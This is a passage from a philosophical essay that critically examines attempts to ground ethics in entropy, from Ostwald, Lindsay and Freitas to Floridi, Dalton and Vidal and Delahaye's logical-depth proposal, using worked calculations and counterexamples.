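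Weber also doubted that advanced cultures use energy more efficiently. He argued that a mechanical loom is not necessarily more efficient than a weaver at a hand loom if one counts all the sunlight stored in the coal that drives it, and that human muscle makes better use of its fuel than any generator. Factories replaced hand weavers because they produced cloth more cheaply, and cost does not depend on energy use alone. Ostwald could define an advanced culture as an energy-efficient one, but then the claim that advanced cultures use energy efficiently would be a tautology.

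Janet Stewart, in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, argues that Weber's dismissal led sociologists to neglect Ostwald's contribution to the study of energy. She may well be right, and how a society gets its energy is worth studying, but her argument doesn't answer Weber's objection about values.

Ostwald's rule is still more sensible than most of its successors because it calls for using energy as well as saving it. He knew that an infinitely slow process would waste nothing but be useless, so he looked for a balance between speed and saving energy. But the rule depends on what counts as the "best use". A prison searchlight may be as efficient as a reading lamp, so someone still has to decide which is the better use of fuel. If the best use is whatever helps people live well, the rule amounts to the ordinary instrumental argument against waste.

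### Order as a duty

In 1959 the American physicist Robert Bruce Lindsay proposed a "thermodynamic imperative", that people should produce as much order in their surroundings as they can, which he called consuming entropy. He accepted that disorder would eventually prevail under the second law of thermodynamics, but thought people should resist it anyway. He added the premise that order is worth having and that people have a duty to supply it because nature tends to destroy it.

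Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), held a similar view but relied less on physics. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he called people "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", but added that human decencies need not vanish in a shipwreck. He later wrote that our main obligation is to create enclaves of order, which will not last unless we keep maintaining them. He also denied that disorder deliberately opposes us. Wiener did not need to derive his values from the second law of thermodynamics, because he took human decencies as a starting point.

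In *Xenology*, a study of extraterrestrial life, Robert Freitas (1979) wanted rules for meeting aliens that assumed nothing about human nature. His "Principal Thermoethic" is that all living beings should minimise the total entropy of the universe, or maximise its negentropy. He derived three duties from this, in order of priority: to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create. He held that beings with more negentropy have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. Under his Rule of Submission, a species should willingly submit to what a more negentropic species does to it if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered.

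The step from physics to ethics here depends on the premise that life's "mission" in the cosmos is to reduce the universe to order. But living things can have an effect without having a mission to produce it. Cows produce methane, for example, but nobody thinks that producing more makes a cow better.

The ranking of rights also gives strange results if negentropy is a thermodynamic quantity. Burning a human body would release about 600 million joules, which would add 2 million J/K of entropy to surroundings at 300 K. Burning a living oak containing five tonnes of dry wood would add about 300 million J/K. By this measure the oak has roughly 150 times as much negentropy as the person, and so greater rights. Freitas would presumably reply that he meant information, since he uses "negentropy" and "information" almost interchangeably, but then the second law would have little bearing on what he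 is trying to maximise.

### Whose entropy, and where

A freezer that turns a kilogram of water into ice lowers the water's entropy by about 1,200 J/K but raises the kitchen's by more. *Beyond fatalism* (Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024) notes that living things also export entropy. Running the freezer would be good on Lindsay's view if only the ice is counted, but bad on Freitas's view, which judges acts by a cosmic standard, because it raises total entropy.

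No act can lower total entropy, so Freitas's rule can at most require people to raise it as little as possible. A person who gives off 100 watts adds about 29,000 J/K a day just by staying alive. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who treated the Earth's resources as a limited stock of low entropy, wrote in 1971 that every baby born now means one human life less in the future. Merlo and Barandiaran call this outlook "decelerationist fatalism" because it leaves people nothing to do but slow the decline. They answer that human societies are part of the Earth system and could reorganise their energy use to replenish that system's potential for life.

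This reply is partly right, because people can live on sunlight, which would mostly turn into heat anyway, and add little to total entropy production. Burning fuel that would otherwise last adds more. Coal can stay in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, and the hydrogen in a star would last much longer if somebody could stop it from burning. An agent that wanted to minimise entropy production would therefore put out the stars if it could, and then forbid anyone to use the hydrogen.

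Vidal, by contrast, considers it "thermoethical" to travel to the stars and use their light for intelligent work. He quotes a 1985 estimate that the Sun sends 81 million gigawatts into space for every person on Earth. But starlight that runs a computer also ends up as heat, so a rule against entropy gives no reason to prefer the computer.

Vidal also cites burning a library as a clear breach of Ostwald's rule, because it destroys knowledge. Burning a library is terrible, but not because of the entropy it produces. Burning ten tonnes of books adds about 500 million J/K. If that is 20,000 books with a million characters each, at eight bits a character, the text contains 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, which multiplied by k ln 2 is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² J/K. Nearly all the entropy comes from the paper, so by Ostwald's rule burning ten tonnes of blank paper would be just as bad.

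Order is not always good, even when people manage to create it. If a climber dies on a mountain and the 40 kilograms of water in his body freeze, his body's entropy falls by nearly 50,000 J/K and its molecules are arranged more neatly than when he was alive, but this does not make his death any less bad.

A prison camp is orderly in another sense. Suppose 1,000 people in a village each independently do one of eight equally likely things at six in the morning. Describing what one person is doing takes three bits, so describing the whole village takes 3,000. In the camp, everybody stands in line at six, so the Shannon entropy is zero. Under a rule that favours order regardless of its purpose, the camp is therefore better than the village.

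Vidal considers a different objection, that disorder can lead to something better. Revolutions have led to fairer societies, and the catastrophe that killed off the dinosaurs allowed mammals to flourish. He answers that such crises may improve organisation in the long run, though he admits that people in the middle of one can't easily tell whether it will. This makes the rule hard to follow, but the same is true of any rule about long-term results. The prison camp is a more serious problem, because its results are known and still count as good under the rule.

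### Damage to informational objects

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also argues that people should oppose entropy, but in his information ethics the word means damage to informational objects, such as their destruction or corruption, rather than thermodynamic entropy. Anything considered as a bundle of data, including a book, a person or a river, counts as an informational object. According to Vidal, Floridi's principles are that people ought not to cause entropy in the "infosphere" (the realm of all such objects), ought to prevent and remove it, and ought to help informational objects flourish. Vidal illustrates these principles with spam, antivirus software and the correction of false statements in Wikipedia.

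This answers the examples of the freezer and the blank paper, but it also means that thermodynamics can't support the view, since the second law has nothing to do with how many Wikipedia articles are false. Floridi relies on the premise that every informational object, including a computer virus, has at least a little worth, which other considerations can override. He can say that deleting the virus is right because the files it would ruin matter more, but he needs some way to compare them. Counting bits won't work, because the virus may be longer than the love letter it deletes.

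Vidal chose not to develop information ethics in his book because he thought that what counts as information depends too much on people's goals. He gives the example of news about a pair of stars, which excites him but may not interest his readers.

### Welcoming the end

In *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876), the German philosopher Philipp Mainländer imagined that God had wanted not to exist. God could not vanish at once, so he broke up into the world, whose parts have been weakening one another ever since, and so the world tends towards nothingness. Mainländer argued from metaphysics more than from physics, but this end resembles the heat death that physicists of his time had begun to discuss. He welcomed it because he believed that it is better not to exist.

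Heat death would be a poor substitute for the nothingness Mainländer hoped for. A universe at maximum entropy would contain no living things, but it would still contain all its energy. If his real objection was to suffering, a lifeless universe might satisfy him, but so might a universe of contented animals, which would have much less entropy.

The contemporary philosopher Drew Dalton agrees with Mainländer that existence is bad, but he does not welcome decay. In *The Matter of Evil* (2023), he argues that everything that exists undergoes entropic decay and contributes to it, and that this makes existence itself an evil. Living things eat one another and break down, and they suffer in the process. Dalton thinks ethics should begin by resisting this condition.

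Dalton's added premise, that decay is evil, is most persuasive when the thing that decays can suffer. If two blocks of iron in an otherwise empty world reach the same temperature, they have decayed in the physicist's sense, but it is hard to see how this wrongs anyone. More entropy also doesn't mean more suffering. A star that explodes in a lifeless galaxy produces far more entropy than a fox in a trap, but only the fox suffers. Dalton could say that decay is evil because it makes suffering unavoidable, but decay also makes dinner with friends possible, since nobody can eat, talk or laugh without dissipating free energy. Whether existence is evil would then depend on how the suffering compares with everything else, which thermodynamics can't settle.

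### Entropy as freedom of choice

Two engineers in Athens have given entropy a much better press. Koutsoyiannis and Sargentis (2025), in *Trade-Off Between Entropy and Gini Index in Income Distribution*, write that high entropy means more possible states, and "hence expanded freedom of choice". Their entropy is a version of Shannon's, applied to incomes:

Φ = −∫ f(x) ln[μ f(x)] dx.

Here f(x) is the density of people with income x, and μ is the average income. If incomes are spread evenly between zero and twice the average, Φ is ln 2 = 0.69. If they are spread evenly between 90 and 110 per cent of the average, Φ is ln 0.2 = −1.6. Φ reaches its maximum of 1 when incomes follow an exponential distribution. About 63 per cent of people then earn less than the average, and 5 per cent earn more than three times the average.

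Koutsoyiannis and Sargentis expect incomes to drift towards this maximum, so they regard a country far from it as unstable. In Bulgaria, Φ averaged 0.12 between 1963 and 1989, under communism, and 0.72 from 1992 to 2023. In Argentina, it averaged 0.25 in the years before 1980 for which they had data, a period with several coups, and 0.77 after 2000. Despite these striking contrasts, four countries chosen for close study are too few to establish how often low entropy comes before an upheaval. Brazil's figure fell to 0.63 in 2005, the year of a scandal over payments to members of parliament. The researchers treat the fall as a sign of instability, but it is hard to see how such payments could have changed incomes across the country so much. A quirk in the data seems at least as likely.

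The link with freedom is weaker still. By Koutsoyiannis and Sargentis's measures, China is the most stable of the large countries they examined, while Britain, France and Germany fall in the area of low stability. Few people would rank the four countries' freedom in that order. They list freedom of choice among the things their data do not let them study, and they decline to give policy advice. Koutsoyiannis is less cautious in a blog post that John Shanahan republished. He ties entropy closely to freedom, condemns what he sees as attempts to impose order by force, and ends with the words "Entropy will win."

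The idea is partly sensible, because people who can choose for themselves often choose differently. Uniform results may therefore be a warning that voters weren't free to choose. Koutsoyiannis and Sargentis mention Bulgaria's 1971 constitutional referendum, in which 99.7 per cent of voters were said to have approved. That result is suspicious even without calculating its Shannon entropy, which is about 0.03 bits, compared with one bit for an even split.

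But variety can exist without freedom. If the commandant of the prison camp rolled an eight-sided die for each prisoner every morning and made him do the task it selected, the camp would have 3,000 bits of entropy, exactly as many as the village. A dictator could also draw everyone's wages at random from an exponential distribution and achieve a perfect Φ of 1. Entropy measures how varied the results are, but someone who values freedom also cares who chose them.

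An earlier presentation, *Entropy and Wealth* (Koutsoyiannis and Sargentis, 2023), describes life as generating new options and increasing uncertainty. Freitas described it as turning chaos into order. Both descriptions are fair, since an animal keeps its own chemistry under tight control and partly for that reason can go to many places that a puddle can't.

### Logical depth

*Universal Ethics* (Vidal and Delahaye, 2019) seeks a definition of organised complexity that any intelligent being could use, including a machine or an alien. Organised complexity is meant to be a value that neither extreme uniformity nor extreme randomness would have. For example, a camp is too uniform when everyone stands in line and too random when the commandant rolls dice.

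They reject measures based on energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson rates complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a thing, but almost no energy flows through a painting, so by this measure it would be worth almost nothing. The energy used to make a thing is no better as a measure, because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce but is quite simple.

Computer scientists offer two other measures. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The string's logical depth, a measure introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, is the time that program takes to run. Three strings of a million digits show how the measures differ.

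| String | Shortest program | Steps needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| The digit 7, repeated | "Print 7 a million times" | About a million |
| Random digits | About 3.3 million bits, because it must contain the digits | About a million |
| The digits of π | A few lines of arithmetic | About 3 × 10¹² by one simple method |

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for the random string, so it doesn't measure organisation. Logical depth is low for both the repeated string and the random one, because a computer can print either almost at once. It is high for π, as long as no equally short program is much faster. Bennett also proved that deep objects can't appear quickly from shallow ones, except by an extremely unlikely accident, so a deep object is evidence of a long history.

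Vidal and Delahaye propose that people should preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever preserves and increases it. A composer increases it by writing a symphony. Recording the symphony helps preserve that complexity, as does founding a library to keep the recording or supporting a government that pays for libraries.

The proposal handles the earlier cases well. A crystal is shallow because a short program can describe its repeating pattern quickly. Twenty thousand books are deep, unlike the same weight of blank paper. The proposal also makes burning the last copy of a book much worse than burning one of a hundred. The prisoners are deep whether they stand in line or follow the dice, so the camp's neatness adds nothing, and each death is a great loss.

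### Objections to valuing depth

No program can work out the logical depth of every string, because there is no general way to be sure that a shorter program doesn't exist. Vidal and Delahaye hope for useful approximations like those already available for Kolmogorov complexity. A program slightly longer than the shortest may also be far quicker. For example, better methods can find a million digits of π in tens of billions of steps, roughly a hundredth of the figure in the table. Bennett's full definition allows for programs a little longer than the shortest, but somebody must decide how much longer, and the depth of π may depend on that choice.

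Two identical books together have hardly more depth than one. This way of counting is harder to accept for minds than for books, because if a computer ran two identical happy minds, deleting one would destroy almost no value. Vidal and Delahaye mention that one could instead add up the depth of each thing separately. That would give the second mind its full value, but it would also mean that printing a million copies of a telephone directory creates a great deal of value.

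Vidal and Delahaye leave open how to combine the depths of different things, and different methods can favour different policies. Suppose one policy gives three regions depths of 1, 5 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher sum (15 against 12) and maximum, while the second has the higher minimum and product (64 against 45). Vidal and Delahaye point out that anyone who wants to maximise happiness faces the same choice.

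A more troubling problem is that valuing depth can conflict with ordinary moral judgement. Applied strictly, it would seem to make a genius worth more than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye reply that treating everyone as equal seems most compatible with democracy and social efficiency. They say that people should prefer totalitarian societies if those were better at preserving and creating complexity, but that democracies seem to do better. They also want society to protect the complexity of murderers, who are as deep as anybody, along with everyone else's. These answers are humane, but a prisoner's objection to totalitarian rule would still stand even if such rule were shown to produce more complexity.

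Things that hardly anyone would compare to a human life can also accumulate depth. Vidal and Delahaye praise the blockchain, the record of transactions behind Bitcoin, for its great depth. Computers extend it by guessing numbers until one passes a test, and by 2025 they were making about 10²¹ guesses a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom supposed, the network makes as many guesses in three and a half days as a brain performs operations in a century. A defender could also count the billions of years of evolution behind each person. But people share nearly all of that history, so if copies add little depth, it counts roughly once for the whole species.

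Vidal and Delahaye's ethics prizes organised complexity, measured by logical depth, and gives pain no weight of its own. It values happiness mainly because happiness helps people survive and build things. A dying patient may be no less complex after an hour of agony than after an hour of peace. If so, preserving her complexity is no reason for a doctor to give her morphine.

Smallpox is a further difficulty, because the virus is the product of a long evolution and survives only in two laboratories. Vidal and Delahaye's first imperative therefore seems to favour preserving the samples. They could answer that the virus killed hundreds of millions of people, each far deeper than the virus, and that scientists have recorded its genome anyway. But most people who want the samples destroyed are thinking of the victims, and would want it just as much if the virus proved deeper than anyone had realised.

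Vidal and Delahaye recommend depth largely because it matches what people already value, such as books, species and works of art, better than either high or low entropy does. But a measure chosen because it agrees with people's judgements can't easily be used to overrule them when the two conflict.

### The disagreement over the sign

Some of these writers disagree less than they seem to, because they use "entropy" for different things, namely heat, damaged records and the spread of incomes. A town council could follow Ostwald by insulating its offices, Floridi by backing up its archives, and Koutsoyiannis and Sargentis by letting its citizens earn varied incomes, all without contradicting itself.

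Wiener and Mainländer both expected the world to run down, but Wiener saw this as a shipwreck and Mainländer saw it as a release. They disagree about whether life is worth living, which no measurement of entropy could settle. Neither can cite the second law as support, because it is compatible with both answers.

One of them may still be right. If most lives are worth living, Mainländer was wrong to be pleased about the end. Even if every writer had agreed that entropy was bad, that would not have shown that the second law made it bad, since they might all have valued things that entropy destroys, such as libraries.

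Ostwald would have told the woman with the bonfire to keep her chairs, or at least to save them for heating in winter. He would have accepted her figure of 200,000 J/K.
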